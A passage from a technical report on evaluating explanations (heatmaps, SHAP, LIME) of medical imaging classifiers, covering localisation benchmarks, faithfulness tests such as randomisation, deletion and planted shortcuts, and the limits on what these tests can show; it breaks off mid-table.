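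Outsiders can learn less about products sold in Europe. The technical file that a notified body assesses is confidential, so researchers rely largely on what vendors choose to publish. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined 14 CE-marked radiology products listed in class IIb (medium-to-high risk) in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*. They searched vendors' websites, open-access papers with a company co-author, and EUDAMED, the EU's device database. They scored each product on 55 questions about its purpose, development, testing, ethics and limits. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%.

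Six of the 14 products explained their output to the user. Only the vendor of Transpara, which helps detect breast cancer on mammograms, had published a check of its explanation. The vendor checked whether the explanation correctly located the disease, so this was also a test of plausibility.

When Fehr and colleagues searched EUDAMED in January 2023, registration was not yet mandatory and only four of the products were listed. None of the entries described how the manufacturer had designed, developed or tested the device.

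The audit probably missed some material, because one researcher did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website. Fehr and colleagues also point out that vendors may have given regulators or customers unpublished information. But a survey cited in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* found a similar gap, with peer-reviewed performance data for only 36 of 100 CE-marked AI products.

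Asking vendors directly does not always work either. For *How AI should be used in radiology*, researchers sought the intended-use statements of 203 CE-marked products, but the vendors of 46 did not reply. These statements describe what a product is for and are far less sensitive than test results.

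## Comparing heatmaps with experts' markings

Comparing a heatmap with experts' judgements, as Ibex did with pathologists', can show that the heatmap marks the right place, but not that it reflects how the model reached its output. This is because a map made without the model can match the experts' markings about as well.

### From a heatmap to an overlap score

To produce localisation evidence, a developer needs scans on which experts have outlined each finding. A heatmap gives every pixel a value but does not outline a region, so the developer sets a threshold and keeps only the pixels with values above it. These pixels form a mask, which the developer compares with the region the experts outlined.

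The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the two regions share by the total area they cover:

IoU = |M ∩ E| / |M ∪ E|

Here M is the mask and E is the experts' region. The result is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they are identical.

The same heatmap can give different IoUs depending on the threshold used to turn it into a mask. Suppose a lesion is 40 pixels square, and the heatmap is brightest at its centre and fades outwards. A low threshold might leave a mask 80 pixels square, which contains the whole lesion but has four times its area, so the IoU is 1,600/6,400 = 0.25. A higher threshold might leave a 50-pixel square, with an IoU of 1,600/2,500 = 0.64. An even higher threshold might leave a 20-pixel square inside the lesion, with an IoU of 400/1,600 = 0.25.

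The hit rate avoids this problem by using only the brightest pixel of each heatmap. If the pixel lies inside the experts' region, it counts as a hit:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

Checking whether a heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside the expert's marking needs no threshold, but it ignores the rest of the map. A heatmap that colours the entire scan still scores a hit if its brightest pixel is on the lesion.

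In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) measured how much the threshold matters, using 984 boxes that radiologists drew around findings on chest X-rays. Qiu drew a box around the largest above-threshold region of each Grad-CAM heatmap and counted the finding as located if the IoU of this box and the radiologist's box reached a set minimum.

| Threshold (share of the map's range) | Median box size relative to the radiologist's | Located, minimum IoU 0.1 | Located, minimum IoU 0.25 | Located, minimum IoU 0.5 |
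|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.80 times | 56.9% | 35.3% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 1.78 times | 58.1% | 36.6% | 7.3% |
| 65% | 1.36 times | 57.8% | 35.4% | 5.3% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 65% more than halved the share of findings located at the highest minimum IoU but barely changed the share at the lowest. The minimum IoU matters even more, since with the threshold at 50% a manufacturer could report that the same heatmaps locate 57% or 12% of findings, depending on the minimum it chose. A reviewer who receives a single localisation figure should therefore ask which threshold and minimum IoU the manufacturer used, and whether it chose them before seeing the results.

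Expert outlines are expensive, and some researchers do without them. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) keeps the top 20% of each heatmap's values and calculates how much of that heat falls inside a fixed area that roughly covers the lungs. This would detect a model that relies on a marker in the corner of the image, but not one that relies on a chest drain inside that area, and a heatmap on the wrong lung would get a perfect score.

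An expert can also rate the maps. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist who did not know which model had produced the heatmaps rated 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

An outline of the lesion may also be too narrow a standard, since radiologists look at the surrounding tissue as well. Lago and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to record which areas radiologists look at. A heatmap could then get credit for highlighting that tissue, although agreement with a radiologist's gaze would still measure plausibility.

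### How heatmaps compare with radiologists

The best-known benchmark is CheXlocalize, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. Two radiologists outlined ten types of finding on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and medical devices such as pacemakers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how closely one group of experts matches another. The team tested seven heatmap methods, and Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate.

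Even so, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76% lower. Heatmaps did worst on small findings and on those with complex shapes. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM's grid was coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells for an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

The benchmark also shows how uncertain the experts' outlines are. The second group's highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. Grad-CAM scored higher than these radiologists on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Its higher score on consolidation is probably due more to the difficulty of outlining the condition than to Grad-CAM's accuracy in finding it.

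An accurate model did not guarantee an accurate heatmap. The classifier detected medical devices very well (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only about 36% of cases.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used a different comparison. They compared heatmaps with networks trained specifically to outline an abnormality, and with a mask that marked the same average location on every scan. For pneumothorax, the heatmaps did not outperform the specialised networks, and most did not beat the fixed mask. (They also ran randomisation and repeatability tests, which do not depend on experts' markings.)

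These studies are several years old, but the gap remains with newer models. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both models on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, while radiologists had a hit rate of 0.888.

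Hit rates vary widely between findings, which the average does not show. The convolutional network's heatmaps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time on the NIH scans, but hit thickening of the lining around the lungs only 5% of the time on the Hanoi scans. A manufacturer that reports one average can therefore improve it by testing on more scans with enlarged hearts.

An enlarged heart is also easy to locate without looking at the scan, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. To find out how much of a localisation score comes from such regularities, Qiu moved each predicted box to another position, such as the centre of the image, without changing its size. At a loose standard, a box in a fixed position located every enlarged heart. Grad-CAM and a closely related method, class activation mapping (CAM), clearly beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings,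 depending on the method and the measure of overlap.

Qiu ran the same check on CheXlocalize, where these two methods beat the moved boxes on two or three findings. Radiologists' own boxes beat the moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested, so the task is possible. A reviewer could reasonably ask any manufacturer for this comparison, since it needs no new scans or markings.

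### A lesion and a hospital marker

Suppose a classifier calculates a pneumonia score by adding 0.2 if the X-ray shows a lesion and 0.8 if it shows a marker that one hospital places in the corner of its X-rays. Real networks rarely add features this neatly. An X-ray with both features scores 1.0, and the lesion is again 40 pixels square.

One explanation method colours a 50-pixel square around the lesion, with an IoU of 0.64. This is a good result by benchmark standards, not far below the radiologists' best average of 0.72. But deleting the lesion from the scan lowers the model's score only from 1.0 to 0.8, while deleting the marker instead lowers it to 0.2.

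A second method highlights the marker and leaves the lesion blank. Its IoU with the expert's annotation is 0 and its brightest pixel falls outside that annotation, but it is the faithful map of the two because it shows where most of the score came from. A reviewer who chose the method that agreed better with the expert would therefore miss the model's reliance on the marker.

A more complete map would colour both regions, with the marker four times as bright as the lesion. If the developer keeps only pixels above half the maximum brightness, the lesion disappears and the IoU is 0. If the threshold is a fifth of the maximum, both regions remain. With a marker 20 pixels square, the IoU is 1,600/2,000 = 0.80, higher than for the map that coloured only the lesion. So the most faithful map could get the best or worst result depending on the threshold, which has nothing to do with the model.

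### What good overlap establishes

Localisation evidence is the right test of any marking that a device offers as part of its answer, such as a fracture detector's box or a heatmap that a radiologist uses to choose a biopsy site. But a manufacturer that wants to offer locations usually has a better option than a heatmap. Arun and colleagues recommend using a model trained to detect or outline abnormalities for this purpose.

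Agreement with experts' markings means one thing when a model is asked to locate a finding and another when a heatmap is meant to explain the model's output. Two papers from 2025 used CheXlocalize for these different purposes. *Beyond Diagnosis* tested how well language models that accept images can point to nine types of finding, so its scores measure the accuracy of the models' answers. *MedicalPatchNet* measured the hit rate and IoU of heatmaps from a classifier with built-in explanations, and compared them with those of Grad-CAM and two similar methods. Its scores show which heatmaps look most like a radiologist's markings, but not which ones best describe how their model works.

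A heatmap that highlights the regions influencing a model's prediction will align with human reasoning only if the model uses the same regions as a person would. *Saliency-Bench*, a general benchmark for heatmaps, leaves out this condition when it describes good methods as highlighting regions that influence predictions, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning".

A map that Qiu made without using the classifier provides some of the strongest evidence against treating overlap as faithfulness. A separate network, which had never been given a diagnosis, compared each patch of a chest X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays, and the map highlighted the patches that looked most unusual. Averaged over eight findings, its localization rate was 50% at a minimum IoU of 0.1, against 48% for CAM and 53% for Grad-CAM. (These figures weight each finding equally, so they differ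 slightly from those in the table.) The study was too small to show that the three methods are equally accurate, but a map that contained no information about the classifier did about as well as two standard explanations of it.

Qiu then multiplied this map by the CAM heatmap and called the result PACE. To measure faithfulness, Qiu covered one small square of each scan at a time, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and checked whether the largest changes occurred where the heatmap was brightest. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the squares by score change gave the same order as ranking them by heatmap brightness.

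| Method | Located, minimum IoU 0.1 | Correlation with changes in the score |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.154 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 |
| CAM | 52.7% | 0.223 |

PACE located findings best but was the least faithful, as one would expect, because it mixes in information that the classifier never used. The method that located findings worst was the most faithful. Qiu recommends PACE for finding the abnormality and CAM for understanding why the model predicted it.

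PACE's lead in locating findings depends on how the predicted boxes are drawn. When Qiu drew them by other rules, PACE located only 42% to 44% of findings, fewer than either of the other methods. Qiu also designed PACE using the same boxes that measured its accuracy. The faithfulness result is more robust. PACE had the lowest correlation on all three types of network Qiu tested, and again on CheXlocalize, although a second measure of faithfulness did not rank the methods consistently. All the correlations are low, so none of the three maps describes the classifier especially well.

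### When a heatmap misses the lesion

A heatmap can work correctly and still overlap poorly with experts' markings. If it colours a hospital's marker, it can warn a radiologist that the model relies on a shortcut. Saporta and colleagues describe such warnings as the original purpose of heatmaps. On this view, a low score indicates a flaw in the model rather than in the heatmap.

Comparing a heatmap with experts' markings tests the model only if the heatmap is faithful to the model. Saporta and colleagues point out that a heatmap can miss the lesion because the model relies on the wrong feature and the map correctly shows it, because the model is sound and the map is wrong, or because both are faulty. The overlap score may be the same in all three cases. They call the second case a "nightmare scenario", because a developer could reject a good model because of an inaccurate heatmap.

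A weaker defence still holds: even if nobody has tested the method, a heatmap on the marker can help the developer decide what to check. The developer can then cover the marker and run the model again to see quickly whether the score depends on it, though the evidence for the shortcut comes from this second run. As the example of the lesion and the marker shows, the check is still needed when the heatmap is on the lesion. Researchers can separately study whether a method would reveal a shortcut at all by training a model to use a known one.

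Chapagai and colleagues tested the related hope that an odd-looking heatmap would alert clinicians to an individual mistake. Experts' markings can't be used to test this for false alarms, because there is no lesion to mark when the model reports a disease that the patient doesn't have. The researchers instead measured how much of each heatmap's colour fell on the chest, adjusting for the size of the chest in the image. Depending on the model and the hospital, 47% to 66% of the positive findings were wrong. If misplaced colour were a useful warning, the heatmaps for the wrong findings should have had less colour on the chest than those for the correct ones.

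On NIH scans, this measure was close to chance at separating correct from wrong positive findings. It scored 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence did better, at 0.646 and 0.660.

The heatmaps were more informative for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where 57% of its positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half whose heatmaps had the most colour on the chest reduced this to 50%, but keeping the half in which the network was most confident reduced it to 42%. When Chapagai and colleagues combined heatmaps and confidence in a check tuned on NIH scans, adding the heatmaps made the check slightly worse at detecting the network's errors in Hanoi.

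Confident false alarms probably have normal-looking heatmaps because they usually come from something in the chest that resembles disease. This is good evidence that clinicians should not take a plausible heatmap as a sign that the diagnosis is correct. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, since a model that relies on one can still be right about most patients. The measure would also classify a heatmap that highlights a chest drain as normal.

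The order in which a reviewer runs the tests therefore matters. Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and asking clinicians to evaluate only the methods that pass all three. A reviewer following this order would reject a method that kept highlighting the hospital's marker without testing whether the model relied on that marker. Testing faithfulness before plausibility would avoid this problem, because a faithful map that missed the lesion would then count against the model.

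## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

A reviewer has to experiment on the model itself to find out whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers randomise the model's weights, remove the parts of the image that a heatmap ranks highest, or apply the explanation method to a model whose predictions have a known basis. These tests have exposed many bad heatmaps, but passing one does not prove that a heatmap is faithful, and different tests often give conflicting results for the same method. The most informative test is probably to train a model to use a shortcut and check whether the explanation reveals it. Explanations have done poorly on this test when the user did not already know what to look for.

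### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test with four steps:

1. Make a heatmap of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and make the heatmap again.
3. Repeat this one layer at a time, working back towards the input, until every weight is random.
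4. Measure how similar the new heatmaps are to the original.

A fully randomised network has learned nothing about disease. If its heatmap still looks like the trained network's, the heatmap does not depend on what the trained network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch on brightness, contrast and pattern, and runs from 0 for unrelated maps to 1 for identical ones.

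In another version of the test, the tester randomly shuffles the diagnoses that label the training data, trains a second network until it has memorised the wrong answers, and compares its heatmaps with those of the properly trained network. If the two networks' heatmaps of a CT scan look the same, they cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Grad-CAM passed both versions on everyday images, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using any model. A radiologist could easily find a crisp outline of the lungs a sensible explanation.

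Maps from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one, could pass or fail depending on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they took account of whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

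### What a pass or a failure means

A method can fail because of the images used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so even a random network's heatmap may highlight it. They trained a network on a different task, telling whether the bottom half of the digit had been deleted. Guided Backpropagation's maps of this network looked clearly different from its maps of a random one. The method had not changed, so its earlier failure was at least partly due to the task. X-rays cropped tightly around one organ might cause the same problem.

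A pass can be just as misleading. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise scores close to the best possible result when the tester uses SSIM. Two maps of random noise have an SSIM near 0, so the tester concludes that the map changed with the model. A program that ignored the model and generated new random noise for every scan would therefore pass easily.

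Binder and colleagues also found that a faithful heatmap should sometimes change very little when a network's later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to a region, such as the empty background of a photograph, later layers cannot use it, so a faithful heatmap will leave that region blank whether or not the later layers are random. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. In one such network, randomising a late layer left many of the output scores close to their original values, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been wrong.

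When the team hid parts of images instead of randomising the weights, the result reversed, and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results also depend on how the tester draws the random weights.

The randomisation test can therefore raise doubts about a method whose maps hardly change, but it is bad at ranking the rest. Every method passed in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma. Across 148 retinal images, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps was never much above 0.25, so the test gave no reason to prefer one method over another.

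Medical researchers do not always interpret a pass so cautiously. *LAYER*, a study of low back pain, reports that importance scores fell significantly after randomisation and takes this as confirmation that its explanations rely on learned weights. That inference is reasonable, but an explanation can depend on the weights and still describe them wrongly. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* more cautiously calls the test the minimum requirement for a method to be measuring the model at all.

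### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues, who compared heatmaps with a fixed mask, also ran the randomisation test on eight methods. They set a pass mark by measuring the SSIM between heatmaps of 50 randomly chosen pairs of images. To pass, a method's maps had to change more when the network became random than they typically did when the patient changed. These are the results from the 2020 preprint of the study:

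| Methods | Pneumothorax model | Pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, smoothed integrated gradients | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients, XRAI | Fail | Fail |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, located both diseases better than any other method but failed the randomisation test on both. A reviewer who had seen only the localisation evidence would have chosen XRAI. Two other methods located pneumonia better with a random network than with a trained one, so the overlap between their maps and the experts' boxes had little to do with the network learning to recognise pneumonia.

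Guided Backpropagation passed on both diseases, although it had failed on everyday images. The plain gradient had passed on everyday images but failed on pneumothorax. A method's result on one model therefore doesn't establish how it will perform on another. A manufacturer that uses Grad-CAM has to test the heatmaps of its own product rather than simply cite the method's pass in 2018.

Arun and colleagues then measured how much heatmaps of the same X-rays differ between separately trained models. They compared maps from two networks of the same design to measure repeatability, and from networks of two different designs to measure reproducibility.

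| | Repeatability (SSIM) | Reproducibility (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, best method (XRAI) | 0.643 | 0.487 |
| Pneumothorax, worst method | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.169 (gradient) |
| Pneumonia, best method (XRAI) | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| Pneumonia, worst method (SmoothGrad) | 0.270 | 0.184 |

For comparison, the outputs of two networks trained to outline a pneumothorax agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.976, and those of two networks trained to draw boxes around pneumonia scored 0.802. No heatmap method met all the study's criteria.

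Low repeatability is a practical problem for a hospital, because its radiologists may see quite different heatmaps after an update that barely affects accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and faithful maps should then differ. High repeatability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. XRAI's maps were the most repeatable but failed the randomisation test, as expected if they depended mostly on the image.

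### Removing what the heatmap highlights

The deletion test checks whether the highlighted parts of an image affect the score. The tester ranks the regions of the image by their brightness in the heatmap, removes the highest-ranked region, runs the model again, and continues down the ranking. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. One common measure is the average fall over all the steps:

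average fall = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σₖ [s(x) − s(xₖ)], for k = 0 to L

Here s(x) is the score for the intact image and s(xₖ) the score after k removals. Suppose a pneumothorax model gives an X-ray a score of 0.9, and the tester removes a tenth of the image at each step:

| | Intact | One tenth removed | Two tenths removed | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap that ranks the chest drain first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
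| Heatmap that ranks the lung first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

The heatmap that highlights the drain is more faithful, and it reveals the shortcut. The insertion test works in reverse. The tester starts with a blank or blurred image, restores the highest-ranked regions first, and checks how quickly the score recovers. Both tests can be run without access to the model's weights.

The main weakness is that an X-ray with pieces missing looks unlike any image in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange, even if the missing piece didn't matter. The score might also rise, since air looks dark on an X-ray and a black patch over the lung could resemble a pneumothorax. Binder and colleagues filled the gaps with a blurred copy of the image to make it look less odd, but the choice of filling can alter the result, as it did in the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues.

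The test can also miss evidence that appears twice, such as pneumonia in both lungs. A heatmap that correctly marked both patches would appear unfaithful at the first step.

*Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) pools results from such tests across 67 studies in radiology, pathology and ophthalmology, the largest pooled set for medical imaging. It defines faithfulness as the correlation between the importance an explanation gives to each region of an image and the change in the prediction when that region is hidden. Average faithfulness was 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP.

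These numbers deserve less weight than the size of the review suggests. The studies' results varied widely, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness in a standard way. The review is also inconsistent, since a later passage puts LIME at only 30–40%. Its conclusion that explanations misrepresent the model "in 55–68% of cases" does not follow from the figures, because a correlation of 0.38 does not mean that 62% of explanations are wrong. LIME may also have an unfair advantage, because it makes its explanations by hiding regions, and the tester judges them the same way. The review is reasonable evidence that faithfulness is often low, but not that LIME is the best method.

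In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) altered images too subtly for people to notice reliably, rather than cutting holes in them, and measured whether the heatmap changed along with the prediction. The best of seven methods scored only 0.25 for sensitivity on chest X-rays, where 1 would mean that the two changed together perfectly. They also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without knowing its internal workings. Its accuracy, measured by AUC, fell by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. Two radiologists trying to identify the altered X-rays were right less than 45% of the time, so a clinician looking at the screen would probably have had no warning.

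This is strong evidence against the prototype's heatmaps, although Zhang and colleagues chose the alterations to cause problems, and ordinary scans may cause fewer. Conversely, someone can manipulate an explanation without changing the model's predictions.

### Retraining after deletion

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a remedy for the problem of unfamiliar images. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered training images. Because this network was trained on images with gaps, if its accuracy falls, the missing pixels must have contained useful information.

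In one study, a network retrained on photographs with 90% of their pixels removed at random still classified about 64% of them correctly, compared with about 77% for intact photographs. Without retraining, accuracy fell sharply. Several popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. To compare eight methods at five levels of removal, with five training runs per combination to average out random variation, a developer would need to train 200 networks. This is probably unrealistic for a large medical model, at least as a routine condition of sale.

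Retraining can show which pixels are informative about the disease, but a reviewer needs to know which ones the product uses. Suppose a pneumonia model relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray, and a faithful heatmap highlights it. The tester removes the marker from every image and retrains, and the new network learns to use the lesions. If its accuracy stays high, the heatmap appears to have highlighted something unimportant, even though the original model depended on the marker.

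### Models whose reasons are already known

A transparent model gives the tester a correct answer to compare the explanation with, which the tests so far lack. The tester builds a model simple enough to read, applies the explanation method as if the model were a black box, and compares the explanation with the model's actual calculation.

For example, suppose a sepsis score adds three points for high lactate and one point for age over 65, and ignores the white blood cell count. For an older patient with high lactate, a faithful list gives lactate three times the weight of age and gives the white cell count no weight. If the explanation method gives the white cell count some weight because it tends to rise with lactate, the tester can see the mistake. The imaginary classifier that adds 0.2 for a lesion and 0.8 for a hospital marker is another model whose weights are known.

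Testing an explanation method on a transparent model is easy to run and interpret, but a method that succeeds on a simple model may fail on a complicated one. LIME explains a model by fitting a simpler one to it, so it should do well when the model is already simple. A deep network, unlike a points score, can respond to combinations of thousands of pixels. Failure on a transparent model is a good reason to reject a method, but a method that passes still needs more testing.

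For images, a researcher can instead design the task so that only one feature can lead to the right answer. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group. To do this well, the network had to use the espresso and ignore the baboon. Heatmaps from both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct photograph. Guided Backpropagation was therefore accurate in an experiment with a known answer, although it had failed the original randomisation test.

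### Planted shortcuts

A planted-shortcut test applies the same idea to the danger that worries clinicians most. A developer could run it as follows:

1. Add a feature that has nothing to do with disease, such as a small text tag, to most of the training X-rays labelled "pneumonia".
2. Train a network on these X-rays, and a second network on the originals.
3. Confirm that the first network uses the tag, by adding it to healthy patients' X-rays and checking that the score rises.
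4. Make explanations for both networks and give them to people who do not know about the tag.

The second network is needed because a heatmap might highlight a tag just for being conspicuous. If both networks' heatmaps highlight the tag, a user cannot tell from them which network has the fault.

Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim reported experiments of this kind, including some on hand X-rays, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They tested heatmaps, explanations based on human concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. None was reliable when the user did not know which shortcut to look for. Results were worst for shortcuts that people cannot easily see, such as a slight blur in the background. Heatmaps also gave false positives, appearing to show reliance on a shortcut in models that did not use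 it.

Blur is a particularly hard case for a heatmap because it has no obvious location. If all the pneumonia scans are slightly blurred and a model relies on that, a faithful heatmap might highlight the edges of the ribs, which would give a radiologist no reason to suspect blur.

Such shortcuts exist in medical data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were trained to recognise specific shortcuts and then tested on whether they could separate COVID-19 patients from others. In COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, the networks could do so from sharpness and contrast. The study found no such shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method examines the data, so it doesn't need an explanation from a model. It can show that a shortcut is available but not that a given product uses it, and someone has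 to think of the shortcut first.

Planting a shortcut tests a combination of explanation method, network type and scan type. It does not test the product itself, which the developer trained on other data, and real shortcuts may be subtler or occur several at a time. Still, the test needs only two extra training runs, and it comes closest to what a hospital would want to know, which is whether its radiologists could tell from the explanation that a model is faulty.

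### COVID-19 models that recognised the data source

In the best-known medical case, researchers did use explanations to find shortcuts, which seems at first to contradict these results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined the kind of model that many groups had reported could accurately detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They concluded that the models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease and failed in new hospitals.

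The cause was how researchers had assembled the training data. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce early in the pandemic, so researchers often took them from one source and other patients' X-rays from another. Anything that differed between the sources then predicted the diagnosis. The team calls this worst-case confounding. Janizek explains in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this confounding lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

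The researchers suspected a problem from the start because so little data was available. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a representative model, varied it to create hundreds more, and classified thousands of X-rays. They tried to identify the shortcuts, which included text markers on the images, only after performance had dropped on new datasets. A team that already distrusts a model and can compare hundreds of versions is much better able to find shortcuts than a radiologist who has a single heatmap and many other scans to read.

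The COVID-19 study is good evidence that explanations can help experts find out what is wrong with a model they already suspect is flawed. The planted-shortcut experiments tested whether explanations alert users who have no such suspicion, and the COVID-19 study is not evidence that they do.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn against treating accuracy in a new hospital as proof that a model is sound, because a shortcut may work there too. If both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable scanners will do well in both, and an external test will not reveal the problem.

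### What mathematics rules out

Some developers argue for a method on the grounds that it obeys sensible mathematical rules. In 2024, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that two of the most popular rules do not guarantee a useful explanation. Their theorem concerns methods that give each input a share of the prediction and meet two conditions:

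- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference between this patient's score and a reference score, such as the average over other patients.
- Linearity: if a model simply adds together a separate calculation for each input, each input's share depends only on its own calculation.

Exact versions of SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, which seem like minimum standards for a faithful explanation. But completeness only requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the reference, while a clinician often wants to know how the model behaves for inputs close to the patient's.

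Suppose a model's only input is lactate, and its score is 0.2 at the reference level of 1 and 0.8 at the patient's level of 4. Completeness requires lactate's share to be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the model does at other levels.

| | Score at 1 | Score at 4 | Share given to lactate | Score at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If lactate rises slightly, model A's score goes up and model B's drops sharply. Their explanations are the same, so nobody could tell from the share of 0.6 which model they were using. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the two models can be identical except in how they use one input.

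Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of sensitivity and specificity, as for a medical test. If a rule uses only the explanation to decide whether a model has some behaviour, such as reliance on a particular feature, its sensitivity and specificity add up to no more than 1 in the worst case, which is no better than random guessing. The theorem assumes that the possible models include pairs like A and B, which is easily true of neural networks.

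Given the theorem, a manufacturer cannot cite its use of SHAP as a guarantee that its explanations reveal how the model would respond to a change. Even exact SHAP values can leave this question open, which also limits what the high rating Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP can show.

The theorem does not prove that SHAP always fails. A particular network may behave smoothly enough for SHAP's shares to be a good guide, but somebody has to check. For a very simple model, such as one that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, even a complete and linear method can be perfectly informative. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, because neither is complete. The plain gradient does, by definition, describe how the score responds to very small changes. But falling outside the theorem is not evidence that a method is faithful.

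The theorem also does not rule out answering questions by running the model directly. To learn what the model predicts at a lactate level of 4.5, a tester can enter 4.5 and run it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly. If a model is suspected of relying on a hospital marker, for example, a tester can cover the marker on a few hundred X-rays and measure how much the scores change. This is probably more reliable than any heatmap, but it requires the tester to already have a specific suspicion.

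### When tests of faithfulness disagree

A reviewer who accepts deletion and similar tests may still find that they rank different explanations highest. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a small model for which three published criteria each rank a different explanation of the same output highest.

The model has four inputs and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation assigns a weight to every input, and its two highest-weighted inputs count as its stated reasons. The criteria are:

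- Infidelity: how far the weights are from the actual falls in the score when each input is removed (lower is better).
- Sufficiency: how much the score falls when only the two stated reasons remain (lower is better).
- Comprehensiveness: how much the score falls without the two stated reasons (higher is better).

| Weights on the four inputs | Stated reasons | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
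|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
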